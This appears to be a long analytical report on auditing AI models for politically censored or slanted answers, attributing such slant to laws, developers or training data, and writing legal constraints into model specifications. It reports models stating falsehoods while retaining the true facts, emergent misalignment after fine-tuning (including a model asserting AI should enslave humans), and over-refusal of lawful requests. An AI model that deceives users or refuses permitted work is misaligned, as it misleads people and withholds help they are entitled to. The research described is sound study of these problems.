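With eight prompts, a single answer changes the rate by 12.5 percentage points. The 95 percent margin of error for a rate *p* measured on *n* independent questions is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a rate of 50 percent, the margin is about 35 points with 8 questions, 17 with 32, 10 with 100 and 5 with 400. The margin for a difference between two such rates is about 1.4 times as large, so some of Frank's gaps of 10 to 20 points may also be noise. But Kimi's change is unlikely to be due to chance alone, so the first eight prompts were probably unrepresentative as well as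 too few.

Published comparisons also use small samples. The Decoder reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested five Chinese models on ten false claims. The models' answers repeated the claims or were evasive 60 percent of the time in English and 67 percent in Mandarin. Ten claims are enough to show that the problem exists, but not to establish a seven-point difference between languages. Repeating each question helps average out random variation in a model's answers, but it doesn't make ten topics representative of everything a law covers.

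AI judges introduce errors of their own. Frank compared them with a human reviewer on 96 answers from models with altered internal processing. The human considered 16 percent evasive in the Party's favour, Claude Haiku 32 percent and Gemini 45 percent, so the AI judges overcounted evasion by a factor of two to three. Gemini flagged 43 answers, and the human agreed on only 14. Most of the others were partly factual or merely vague. Gemini also produced Frank's steering scores, so they are more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how much each one steers.

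Yang and colleagues found the opposite error. Their main judge, Claude Opus 4.7, was usually right when it flagged an answer as favouring the official account, but it found fewer than half of the answers that human experts flagged. An auditor can correct for both kinds of error by having people score a random sample:

corrected rate = judge's rate × precision ÷ recall

Precision is the share of the judge's flags that people confirm, and recall is the share of people's flags that the judge also makes. Opus flagged 10.9 percent of all answers, with a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.44, which gives a corrected rate of about 21 percent. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the 200 answers the experts scored are typical of the rest.

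Human scores are not perfectly reliable either. Yang and colleagues' three experts agreed almost completely on which answers were refusals (0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) but much less on which favoured the official account (0.39). The choice of judge also affects comparisons between countries. Chinese models favoured the official account 3.2 times as often as the other models when Opus judged the answers, but only 1.6 times as often when GPT-5.5 or the majority of the experts did.

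Question format can also distort results. When Ozerov forced models to answer yes or no, some results changed substantially, and the models reasoned much more about which answer was expected. Auditors should mainly use questions that resemble real requests, including routine tasks. In some of Ozerov's tasks, models inserted official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China, although the requests were only indirectly political.

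### Knowledge that a model does not state

Some auditors use a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal states (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt). Frank's probes separated politically sensitive prompts from harmless ones perfectly in all nine models. This does not prove that the models have a hidden censorship mechanism, because a probe was just as accurate at separating food from technology, and even at matching labels that Frank assigned at random. There were only 48 prompts, and the model represented each one with thousands of numbers, so some combination of those numbers could always fit the labels.

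A better test is to train the probe on five political topics and try it on a sixth. In eight models, the probes still got 94 to 100 percent right on average, which suggests that the models represent political sensitivity as a general idea. But the probe for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini reached 99 percent, so a model that represents a topic as sensitive does not necessarily censor it.

A model that gives a false or evasive answer may still have learned the true one. GLM-Z1 evidently had, since it had given the facts in English. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models often give false answers on censored subjects but sometimes answer the same kind of question correctly. An auditor who asks only once could therefore wrongly conclude that a model lacks the information.

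Frank also examined this by intervening in the internal processing of four models, and concluded that training had mostly taught the models how to handle sensitive facts and had not erased the facts. The results support this conclusion only weakly. Across three of the models, accurate answers rose from 15 to 17 out of 32 and partly accurate ones from 5 to 7. The fourth, Qwen3-8B, began to confuse events, for example by replacing Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor. The intervention had apparently disturbed its factual knowledge too, so its errors don't show that it had never learned the facts.

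### Government evaluations of Chinese models

The US government published its first major evaluation of this kind on 30 September 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, mostly of capability or security. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

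The censorship test had 190 open-ended questions, in English and Chinese, about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading Party talking points in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones. The American models did so in 2 to 3 percent. The pattern persisted when CAISI ran the weights locally.

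A result of 12 percent against 3 can accurately be described as "four times as many", but that phrase sounds more dramatic. CAISI's evaluators also work for a rival government, whose commerce secretary used the announcement to declare that "American AI dominates". Independent researchers have found similar differences between Chinese and American models, which makes the basic result credible. But CAISI looked only for Chinese narratives, so its test cannot show whether American models favour the US government's positions.

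CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, this time in four languages. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* defines the score as the average percentage of Party talking points that a model's answers agree with. Kimi scored about 26 percent in Chinese, similar to DeepSeek's R1-0528, 7 percent in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had enlarged the set of questions and talking points, so these scores cannot be compared with those in the DeepSeek report to conclude, for example, that Kimi was twice as slanted as V3.1.

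Later evaluations have not always covered political answers. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, gives results for capability and cost but none for censorship. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with another House committee on 20 November, warned that the behaviour of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". It also pointed out that companies can adapt and rename a model without disclosing its origin, so even a product without a Chinese name may need testing.

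### A worked score table

Suppose an auditor tests two invented models, Alder and Birch, for the Estavian restriction on the Port Velis death toll. Each model gets 100 questions about the toll and 100 matching questions about a shooting in another country, where historians also dispute the official figure. Two people score every answer.

| Answers out of 100 | Alder: Port Velis | Alder: comparison | Birch: Port Velis | Birch: comparison |
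|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 40 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Steered towards the government's account | 9 | 1 | 55 | 1 |
| Left out an expected fact | 14 | 11 | 60 | 12 |
| Stated something false | 6 | 5 | 49 | 5 |
| Neither refused nor steered | 51 | 97 | 43 | 97 |

The omissions and false statements overlap with steering, so the columns do not add up to 100. Birch steers 55 of its 98 answers about Port Velis, or 56 percent, and in most of these it gives the official figure of 12 as an established fact. Counting only refusals would make Birch look unrestricted, because it refuses 2 percent of the questions on each subject. Alder's main restriction is easier to notice because the model refuses 40 questions. It also steers 9 of the 60 it answers, or 15 percent.

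Alder answers without steering 51 times and Birch 43 times. The margin of error for that difference is about 14 points, so the auditor cannot say which model is more restricted overall. But the differences in how often the models refuse and how often they steer are far too large to be due to chance.

The auditor then repeats the test on a downloaded copy of Birch, and 53 of the 100 answers about Port Velis still favour the government's account. If Birch's developer had published a register entry describing its downloadable models as unaffected, that entry would be wrong, whatever caused the slant.

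## Telling legal mandates from developer choices and training data

Even a downloaded copy of Birch, the invented model, favours Estavia's official death toll for Port Velis, so the slant is probably in its weights. An auditor still cannot conclude that section 14 of the Historical Records Act caused the slant. Birch's developer may have trained it on newspapers that always printed the government's figure, or may have wanted to please Estavian customers. To attribute the slant to the law, the auditor needs good reason to believe that Birch would have answered differently without the law.

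Researchers can't observe how Birch would answer if section 14 didn't exist, so they compare models from countries with different laws. But compared with an American company, a company in Beijing also trains on more Chinese text, employs more people who grew up in China and has more Chinese customers. If the Chinese company's model refuses more political questions, that alone doesn't show whether the cause is a legal mandate, developer policy or emergent bias.

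### What a gap between countries can show

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu found that Chinese models refused questions about Chinese politics much more often than American models did. They put 145 questions to four Chinese and five American models, usually asking each question in 100 separate conversations. They took the subjects from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 3 percent of the time.

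Some Chinese models also more often gave answers that left out the key facts. DeepSeek did so about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the GPT models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

Pan and Xu tested two explanations that do not involve regulation. If Chinese training text were the whole cause, each model would refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. The models did refuse more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. If weaker technology or different customers were the cause, Chinese models would also do badly on harmless subjects. But the gap between the two groups shrank considerably on 30 less sensitive questions.

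The answers to the less sensitive questions are good evidence against a general weakness in Chinese models. They are less useful for ruling out training data as an explanation, because Chinese censors remove sensitive subjects in particular from the web, and a model trained on the censored web would have gaps on those subjects.

An auditor therefore has to distinguish information a model suppresses from information it lacks. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* notes that some apparent refusals are only statements that the model has no information about the politician. A lack of information does not explain an omission if the model gives the missing fact in another language, or in its written reasoning, as DeepSeek did in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*.

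Neither of Pan and Xu's tests rules out a company's own wish to avoid controversy at home as a cause. They conclude only that regulation "may be an important factor", and say that their study does not establish a causal link.

### Changing only the country in a request

Liu and colleagues avoid some of these problems by comparing each model with itself. In September 2026 they reported tests of ten models: four from American companies (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), four from Chinese companies (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6), and two small open-weight models (Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B).

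The researchers wrote requests about 18 policies, all for lawful and nonviolent activities. Each request had a version set in China, one in a foreign democracy and one in a fictional place. For a pension reform, the cities were Chengdu and Xi'an, Paris and Toulouse, or the invented Ashford and Northgate. The three versions differed only in the cities and the name of the government.

| Models | Refused: China | Refused: foreign country | Refused: fictional place |
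|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The Chinese models refused 62 percentage points more often when the request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign country. General caution about politics would not explain this gap, because a model that was cautious about all politics would refuse all three versions about equally often. Kimi, for example, gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it declined and directed the user to official channels.

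Liu and colleagues also varied what the user wanted to do. Half the requests were for help organizing other people, for instance in a petition, a strike or a peaceful protest, and half were for help with research or writing that the user would do alone. Both halves included some requests that supported the government and some that opposed it. The Chinese models' refusal rates, averaged over the three settings, were as follows.

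| Position | Working alone | Organizing others |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Opposes the government | 41.7% | 65.7% |

The models refused to help organize the government's supporters more often than they refused to help write criticism of it. Organizing raised the refusal rate by 27 points on average, and opposing the government raised it by 15. Protecting the government from criticism is therefore unlikely to explain all the refusals, since a peaceful rally in its favour doesn't criticize it.

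This pattern fits a theory of Chinese censorship that Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts proposed in 2013. They found that censors tolerated much criticism of the government but deleted posts that might lead to collective action. Rulers can learn about corrupt officials and failing policies from criticism. Organizing is more dangerous to them because people hesitate to protest when they don't know how many others will join. Even a patriotic march shows its participants that they can gather in large numbers, and they might later do so for a different purpose. A general reluctance to help with organizing explains little of the result, since organizing an apolitical community activity raised refusals by only 8 points.

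The wording of Chinese law also fits this theory. The Interim Measures require a security assessment of services with a "capacity for social mobilization", whatever the mobilization is for.

Liu and colleagues do not claim that the law caused the pattern. Their experiment shows that the models treat China differently, but not why or at which stage of development the difference arose. They leave open three explanations for how widely the models refuse: developers' caution under uncertain rules, safety training whose effects spread to related subjects, and training data that includes state media.

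Chinese content rules are unlikely to have shaped the American models, yet those models refused 23 percent of the requests about China and almost none of the others. They may have learned from their training data that protest in China is dangerous, and refused in order to protect the user. The gap in refusal rates between requests about China and other requests was 62 points for the Chinese models and 23 for the American ones, which leaves 39 points that need another explanation. Chinese law could plausibly explain much of that difference, but so could Chinese training data and the companies' own policies.

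The gap was also about 42 points smaller when the researchers asked the Chinese models in Chinese, which is surprising if a Chinese law was the cause. Part of the reason is that the models deflected more often in Chinese, for example by recommending official channels without refusing outright. Deflections made up 23 percent of political answers in Chinese and 2 percent in English. Counting them as refusals widens the gap in Chinese, but it is still smaller than in English.

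### Eight models and seventy labelings

Liu and colleagues also tested whether Chinese models are especially cautious about politics or about harmful requests in general. They matched 58 harmful political requests (such as election manipulation) with 58 non-political ones of similar severity (such as hacking). They then calculated a difference-in-differences, which compares two gaps.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese models refuse 70 percent of the political requests and American models refuse 40 percent, a gap of 30 points. For the non-political requests, the rates are 90 and 78 percent, a gap of 12 points. Subtracting this general difference in caution leaves 18 points of specifically political caution. The real estimate was 18.4 points.

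Chance could produce such a figure if, for example, the four Chinese companies in the sample happened to be unusually cautious about politics for unrelated reasons. The researchers used a randomization test to see how easily this could happen. If a developer's country made no difference, any four of the eight models could carry the label "Chinese", and there are 8! / (4! × 4!) = 70 ways to choose those four. The researchers calculated the difference-in-differences for each labeling. In 17 of the 70, the result was at least as large as the real one, and this proportion, 0.243, is the p-value.

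A one-sided p-value is the share of the 70 labelings that give a result at least as large, in the predicted direction, as the true labeling does. The true labeling is one of the 70, so the p-value can't fall below 1/70, or about 0.014. Adding models would lower this minimum, but adding questions would not, because the labels belong to the models. With five models on each side, there would be 252 labelings and the minimum would be about 0.004.

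A p-value of 0.243 is weak evidence of specifically political caution, but eight models are too few to rule out even a substantial effect. Inferring the effect of a national law from a handful of companies is difficult for the same reason. The experiment with place names is more convincing because it compares each model with itself.

### State influence without a legal constraint

A government can also influence a model whose developer it does not regulate, by controlling the text the model learns from. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced this influence in six studies, five of them about China.

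The researchers first searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese portion, shared long passages with articles that the Communist Party's Publicity Department had scripted or that a state-backed study app had distributed. Among documents mentioning particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer could not remove most of this material by excluding official websites.

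Developers of commercial models do not publish their training data, so the researchers tested what those models had memorized. They gave GPT and Claude models the first half of 20-word phrases typical of the state-coordinated articles. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, which suggests that their training data included such text.

The researchers then trained an American open-weight model, Llama 2, on additional Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80 percent of the time. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said it was, while the model retrained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country. Other Chinese text also made answers more favourable, but scripted articles had the largest effect.

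This experiment changed one possible cause and measured the result, unlike comparisons between countries. However, it may exaggerate the effect of state media on commercial models, because Llama 2 had previously been trained on relatively little Chinese text.

In another study, nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75 percent of the time. For questions that did not concern China, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time, as they would by guessing. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, the less free the press was, the more models' answers in the local language tended to favour the government.

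OpenAI did not have to satisfy Chinese regulators when it built GPT-3.5, so the model's more favourable answers in Chinese are better described as emergent bias than as a mandated position, even though a government helped produce the text behind them. A Chinese developer may have trained its model on the same text, so an auditor who finds pro-government language in that model's answers cannot assume the developer added it to comply with the law. State media in the training data is a less plausible explanation for refusals, because news articles rarely contain them.

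### Different developers under one law

Comparing companies within a country holds national law constant, which helps reveal developers' choices. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people in whichever of the six official United Nations languages each model supported. In a new conversation, each model then rated how favourable its own description was, from very negative to very positive. The researchers grouped the people under 61 labels, such as support for the European Union or for nationalization, and compared the average ratings.

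The largest differences between countries were predictable. American models in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable to people associated with equality and environmental protection, and xAI's Grok to those associated with national sovereignty and centralized authority. Among Chinese models, Alibaba's was comparatively favourable to people who support the United States and Europe, and Baidu's to those who support China and Russia. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu designed its model for the Chinese market while Alibaba wanted to compete internationally.

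Chinese content rules apply to both Alibaba and Baidu, so the law alone cannot explain the difference between their models, and at least one company must have had some choice. The law may still have influenced one or both models, because two companies can comply with the same law in different ways, one by refusing a question and the other by steering the answer.

Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify causes, because most developers disclose too little about how they build their models. Each model also rated its own descriptions, so a model might appear more favourable simply because it gives more generous ratings. This affects comparisons between groups of people less than it affects a model's overall average.

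### Does refusal follow the topic or the severity?

A model may refuse a question because it mentions Tiananmen or because its wording is aggressive. Frank suggests separating these causes by asking about each topic in neutral, pointed, accusatory and provocative terms. A rule against a topic should produce refusals even for neutral questions such as "What happened at Tiananmen Square?", while ordinary safety training should produce more refusals as the wording becomes more extreme.

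To apply this to Port Velis, an auditor would ask neutral and provocative questions about both the Port Velis shootings and a comparable shooting abroad. If the model refuses 80 percent of the neutral questions and 85 percent of the provocative ones about Port Velis, but almost none about the foreign shooting, its refusals depend on the topic. If it refuses 5 percent of the neutral questions and 40 percent of the provocative ones on both subjects, its refusals depend on how provocative the question is.

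Frank reports that Chinese models refuse questions based on their topic and that Microsoft's Phi-4 refuses them based on the severity of their wording, but the evidence about Phi-4 is thin. In Frank's main comparison, Phi-4 refused only questions in Chinese, and all the Chinese questions were accusatory or provocative, so it was never asked a neutral question in that language. The test is sound, but an auditor would need to use all four levels of severity in every language.

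Refusal by topic does not prove a legal mandate, either. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* found that Meta's Llama 3.1, like DeepSeek's R1, refused political content that had hardly any malicious intent. A company can decide to avoid a subject, and training meant to prevent harassment or extremism can make a model avoid it by accident. The test is most useful for ruling out concern about aggressive wording as the main cause of refusals.

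### When a developer restricts more than the law requires

Even when a law did cause a restriction, the developer may have over-complied by making it broader than the law requires. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. The Interim Measures do not, on any reasonable reading, prohibit travel advice.

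The four Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested refused 42 percent of requests that criticized the government without trying to organize others. The models' other refusals fit a theory of Chinese censorship, but that theory holds that censors tolerate much criticism of this kind. The models do not seem to have refused these requests because they mistook them for attempts to organize people. The researchers also asked the models to classify the same requests by their potential for collective action. Three of the models classified every request, and those three correctly labeled 95 percent of this criticism as involving no mobilization.

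Companies over-comply because a forbidden answer usually costs them more than an unnecessary refusal. A company does better to refuse whenever the chance of punishment multiplied by its cost is greater than the value of answering. If an answer is worth 1 yuan and a punishment costs 10,000, the company loses money on average by answering any question with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of punishment. China's limit on refusals discourages companies from refusing some questions, but they can steer the answers instead.

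Vague laws increase over-compliance because developers find it harder to rule out a small risk of breaking them. They also make over-compliance harder to measure. An auditor can easily see that a filter removing the names of army units goes further than section 14, which covers only the death toll. But nobody can say exactly where a ban on "harming the nation's image" ends, so a developer can defend almost any refusal as compliance.

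Any compliance beyond what the law requires is developer policy. However, a government that combines a vague rule with a severe penalty can expect companies to over-comply, and it shares responsibility for the result. An auditor should report the requirement and the excess separately, as the register entry for Port Velis does.

### Grading the evidence

The evidence for a legal cause comes in several kinds, and some kinds exclude more of the alternatives than others.

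| Evidence | What else could explain it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The model's behaviour matches the text of a law | Training data, company policy or coincidence | Low |
| The behaviour changed after a rule took effect | A new model version, bad publicity or other events at the time | Moderate |
| The same product answers differently in different countries | Commercial localization or informal pressure | Moderate to high |
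| Training records give the law as the reason | Incomplete or misleading records | High |
| The developer admits that it acted to comply | An attempt to blame the law for its own choice | High if specific, low if vague |

**Match with the legal text.** A match with a narrow, arbitrary rule is stronger evidence of a legal mandate than a match with a broad one such as "core socialist values", which fits many kinds of behaviour. If Birch gives only the official figure of 12 but freely discusses the army units and the calls for an inquiry, its restriction covers only what section 14 covers. Even so, Birch may have learned the figure from Estavian newspapers, if they repeated it often enough.

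The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested dates from before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. Its refusal rate was 10 percent, far below those of the later Chinese models. The law could explain the difference, but ChatGLM is also a different model, and its academic origins may have made its developers less inclined to censor. In addition, the regulator had published a draft of the measures in April 2023, so developers could have started to comply before August.

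An auditor would learn more by comparing two versions of one model, one from before the law and one from after. If a version of Birch from 2024 already steered half its answers about Port Velis, a law passed in 2026 cannot have been the original cause. If steering rose from 5 to 55 percent after the law, the auditor should check whether it also rose in answers about the foreign shooting or in models that the law does not cover. The Qwen models that Frank compared all came out after the Interim Measures took effect, so the trend among them cannot show what those rules changed.

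**Difference between country versions.** When a company uses the same weights everywhere, a different answer in Estavia must come from something the company added for that country, so training data, staff and general safety policy are poor explanations. The company might still have changed the answer to please local customers or because of informal pressure from a minister, so the auditor should check whether the change covers only what the law restricts. The auditor can't make this comparison if the company gives everyone the restricted version.

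**Training records.** An instruction to data labellers that cites section 14 shows both what the developer did and why. Earlier drafts of the instruction are especially useful because they can show what the model was supposed to say before legal review. Chinese developers' filings contain some of this evidence, but outsiders cannot see them. A record labelled only "safety" proves less, because companies use that word for both legal compliance and their own policies.

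A developer's dated register entry that names a law, a topic and a method is strong evidence of a legal mandate, particularly if tests confirm it. A statement about complying with "applicable laws" is too general to be strong evidence. A chatbot's own explanation does not count as an admission by its developer.

Statements by regulators can also help. Pan and Xu quote the Chinese regulator's report on a 2025 campaign, which says that companies including 360 improved their models' accuracy in blocking "politically sensitive and pornographic content". The report is direct evidence that official pressure changed some companies' systems, but it doesn't identify the cause of any particular answer.

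Different kinds of evidence strengthen a conclusion more than additional evidence of the same kind. By asking Birch a thousand more questions about Port Velis, researchers could measure its slant more precisely, but they would gain no new evidence about why the developer trained it that way.

### From evidence to wording

An auditor who has found a restriction can look for its origin in seven steps.

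1. Find a law, regulation, order or contract that applied to this developer and product when the model gave the answer. If there is none, do not call the position mandated, but look for informal pressure.
2. Check whether the model knows the missing fact, by asking in other languages and reading its written reasoning where available.
3. Ask the same questions of models that the law does not cover. If they answer in the same way, training data may explain at least part of the result.
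4. Change the country, the topic and the severity of the wording one at a time.
5. Compare versions from before and after the rule, and versions for different countries.
6. Ask the developer for its records and a specific explanation, and check both against the tests.
7. Separate what the rule requires from anything the developer added.

The wording of the auditor's conclusion should depend on how far the evidence goes.

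| Confidence | Minimum evidence | Wording for Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained | A reliable difference in answers, but no matching rule | "Birch steers answers about the Port Velis death toll. We have not established why." |
| Possible | A rule that applied to the developer and matches the behaviour | "The steering is consistent with section 14. Training data or company policy could also explain it." |
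| Probable | A matching rule, tests of the main alternatives, and a change over time, a difference between country versions or an official account of enforcement | "Section 14 probably contributed to the steering." |
| Established | Specific records or a specific admission, which the tests confirm | "The developer trained Birch to give the official figure in order to comply with section 14." |

If the developer went further than the law requires, the auditor should add a separate sentence at any level, such as "Birch also refuses questions about the army units, which section 14 does not require."

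By this standard, Liu and colleagues' experiment alone would support the wording "consistent with Chinese regulation". Combined with Pan and Xu's tests of other explanations and the regulator's account of its campaign, it supports the stronger claim that regulation probably contributes to political refusals by Chinese models as a group. An auditor with only one DeepSeek answer about Taiwan should say no more than "consistent with", because the same answer could result from a legal requirement, the company's own choice or newspapers in the training data.

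## Writing legal constraints into a model's values

A developer that decides to obey section 14 in Estavia has to tell its model what to do about the Port Velis death toll. The natural place is the model specification, where the developer can record the law as an outside rule:

> Section 14 of Estavia's Historical Records Act lets us give people in Estavia only the government's death toll for Port Velis, which is 12. Attribute the figure to the government and tell the user that the law limits the answer. Do not apply this rule anywhere else. Drop it if Estavia repeals section 14.

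Or it can write down the official account as something for the model to learn:

> Twelve people died at Port Velis. Higher figures are hostile rumours.

The first version lets the model distinguish the official figure from the historians' estimates, while the second has trainers reward it for stating the official figure to everyone as fact.

This is not quite the same as choosing between a system prompt and the weights, because a developer can train a model to follow local rules in general and then supply section 14 in a system prompt. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* discusses a related idea, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's "internal point of view", which means accepting law as a standard for one's own conduct, not just obeying it to avoid punishment. A developer could design a model to accept section 14 in that sense without training it to treat 12 as the true figure. Judges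 do something similar when they apply laws they think are mistaken.

| | Outside rule | Trained in as true |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | The model can name the law and attribute the official figure | The model presents the official figure as its own finding |
| Reliability | Fails if the model overlooks the rule or a user talks it out of it | Needs no prompt or filter, but can fail in some languages or wordings |
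| Spread | Stops at the border, if the location data is right | Reaches every customer and every downloaded copy |
| Repeal | The developer deletes the rule | The developer retrains and retests, and old copies keep the falsehood |

The best argument for training the official account into a model is reliability. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025) tested models on the rules in the *Bluebook*, a long and convoluted American manual of legal citation, and concluded that AI able to follow contested, changing bodies of law seemed a long way off. But models have improved greatly since May 2025, section 14 is far simpler than the *Bluebook*, and a filter can catch some of a model's mistakes. Training does not guarantee compliance either, since Qwen3 models sometimes give true answers on censored subjects.

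The outside rule is clearly better on the other three criteria. The difference is greatest after a repeal. If Estavia's next government opens the archives and abolishes section 14, a company with an outside rule can correct its answers the same day, while a company that trained the falsehood into its model has to find out what else the training changed.

### Training a model to contradict what it has learned

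Training a model to state a falsehood may affect its behaviour on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this kind of broad effect emergent misalignment. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) describes the best-known case, in which researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers on unrelated tasks about 20 percent of the time, up from zero. For example, it gave malicious advice and asserted that AI should enslave humans. The paper argues that training models to deny having preferences could likewise make them less honest elsewhere. This prediction rests on an analogy with insecure code, which is harmful in a way that a wrong death toll in a history answer may not be.

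In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested falsehoods with no harmful content. They had a model write wrong answers to questions on mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, then rewrite them three times to make them worse. They sorted the results into five levels of wrongness and trained separate copies of Qwen3.6-27B on each level. On trivia, answers from a smaller Qwen model ranged from placing the Eiffel Tower in Madrid to describing it as floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

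The researchers then asked the trained copies open-ended questions on other subjects. After training on the mildest mathematical errors, 4 percent of the answers were misaligned, compared with more than 60 percent after training on the worst. Copies trained on correct answers gave misaligned answers at the same rate as the original model. The badly affected copies had lost little general ability, and in multiple-choice tests they still assigned a higher probability to the true answers than to the false ones they had learned to write.

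A second experiment comes closer to a legal mandate because it changed one fact at a time. The researchers chose 12 recent events whose true outcome the model clearly favoured, and generated two sets of training data for each false outcome. For the first, they instructed a model to assert the falsehood and never acknowledge that it was false. For the second, they described a coherent world in which the falsehood was true. They removed these instructions before training the copies, leaving only questions and answers.

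To measure what the researchers call "belief", they used a probe to score how true different statements looked to the model:

surviving belief in the truth = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) ÷ standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts

A high value means the model still represents the true outcome as true, although it now asserts the false one. Across the facts trained with the first kind of data, this value correlated with misalignment at 0.96 on one set of test questions, excluding an outlier about Pluto, and at 0.77 on another. The coherent stories caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

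If this result applies to legal mandates, a developer that trains its model to recite the official toll, while the model still represents the higher estimates as true, may damage the model's behaviour elsewhere. The developer could reduce the damage by inventing a convincing history in which only 12 people died and training the model on it. But this would be worse for users, because the model could no longer draw on the true figures even to warn them that something was missing.

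The usual safeguards would not help the developer notice the problem in advance. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.2 percent of any false dataset, and an AI judge flagged at most 1.2 percent. Measuring traits such as dishonesty showed that the data was false, but not which version would do more damage.

The evidence is limited. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested one fine-tuning method on two model families, Qwen and Gemma. They did not test censorship, which they expect to differ because it often trains a model to deflect questions or withhold information. Their two kinds of data also differ in wording, so belief may not be the only cause of the gap between them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that ordinary fine-tuning shapes a model's actions, not its beliefs, and may teach only a simple reflex. If so, what a model learns to say about Port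 Velis might never affect anything else it does.

Qwen is some weak evidence on the other side. Alibaba develops it under Chinese content rules, yet the unmodified model that these experiments started from behaved well. Nobody outside Alibaba knows how many false assertions its training included, or whether other training masked their effects. Earlier research cited by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that mixing in other training can keep the problem from showing up in general tests, while it remains for questions that resemble the original training data. None of the published 2025 and 2026 experiments covered here trained a model on a falsehood that a real government requires and then measured its behaviour on other subjects.

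### OpenAI's exception for legal compliance

Kembery, Lambert and colleagues note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (2026) that developers have little independent guidance on writing specifications. OpenAI's Model Spec deals with local law more explicitly than most company documents, so its wording is worth reading closely.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks its instructions at five levels, which from highest to lowest are root, system, developer, user and guideline. "Assume an objective point of view" and "Do not lie" are both user-level rules. The Spec's limit on localization protects every rule above guideline level, so OpenAI could not slant ChatGPT's account of a massacre merely to suit local taste. The exception for legal compliance removes that protection where a law requires the slant.

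A separate rule, "Comply with applicable laws", restores some of it. Changes made to comply with the law must preserve users' agency and their ability to form informed opinions, and ChatGPT must mark what it omits or adds. OpenAI also makes obedience subject to the "red-line principles", the commitments at the top of the Spec, such as the ban on manipulation. To uphold them, models may add context, provide safety-critical information or refuse.

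The February 2026 post, in which OpenAI ruled out changes to the substance or balance of facts, has no such exception. Both commitments can hold if "localization" in the post means only changes that OpenAI chooses to make. But in the same post, OpenAI describes respecting local laws as part of making AI locally relevant and expects some omissions for legal reasons. An answer about Port Velis without the historians' estimates has lost part of its substance, even if a notice tells the reader about the omission. Read literally, the February commitment is therefore false for any answer that omits an important fact because of a law. OpenAI could fix this by repeating the Spec's exception in the post.

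Even with the exception, the two texts do not allow every legal demand. Suppose that Estavia makes three in turn:

1. *Leave out the historians' estimates.* ChatGPT may comply if it marks the omission.
2. *Add the government's figure.* ChatGPT may comply if it identifies the addition.
3. *State that 12 people died, as an established fact and without a notice.* ChatGPT may not comply, because it could not identify the addition. It would have to refuse, or OpenAI would have to leave.

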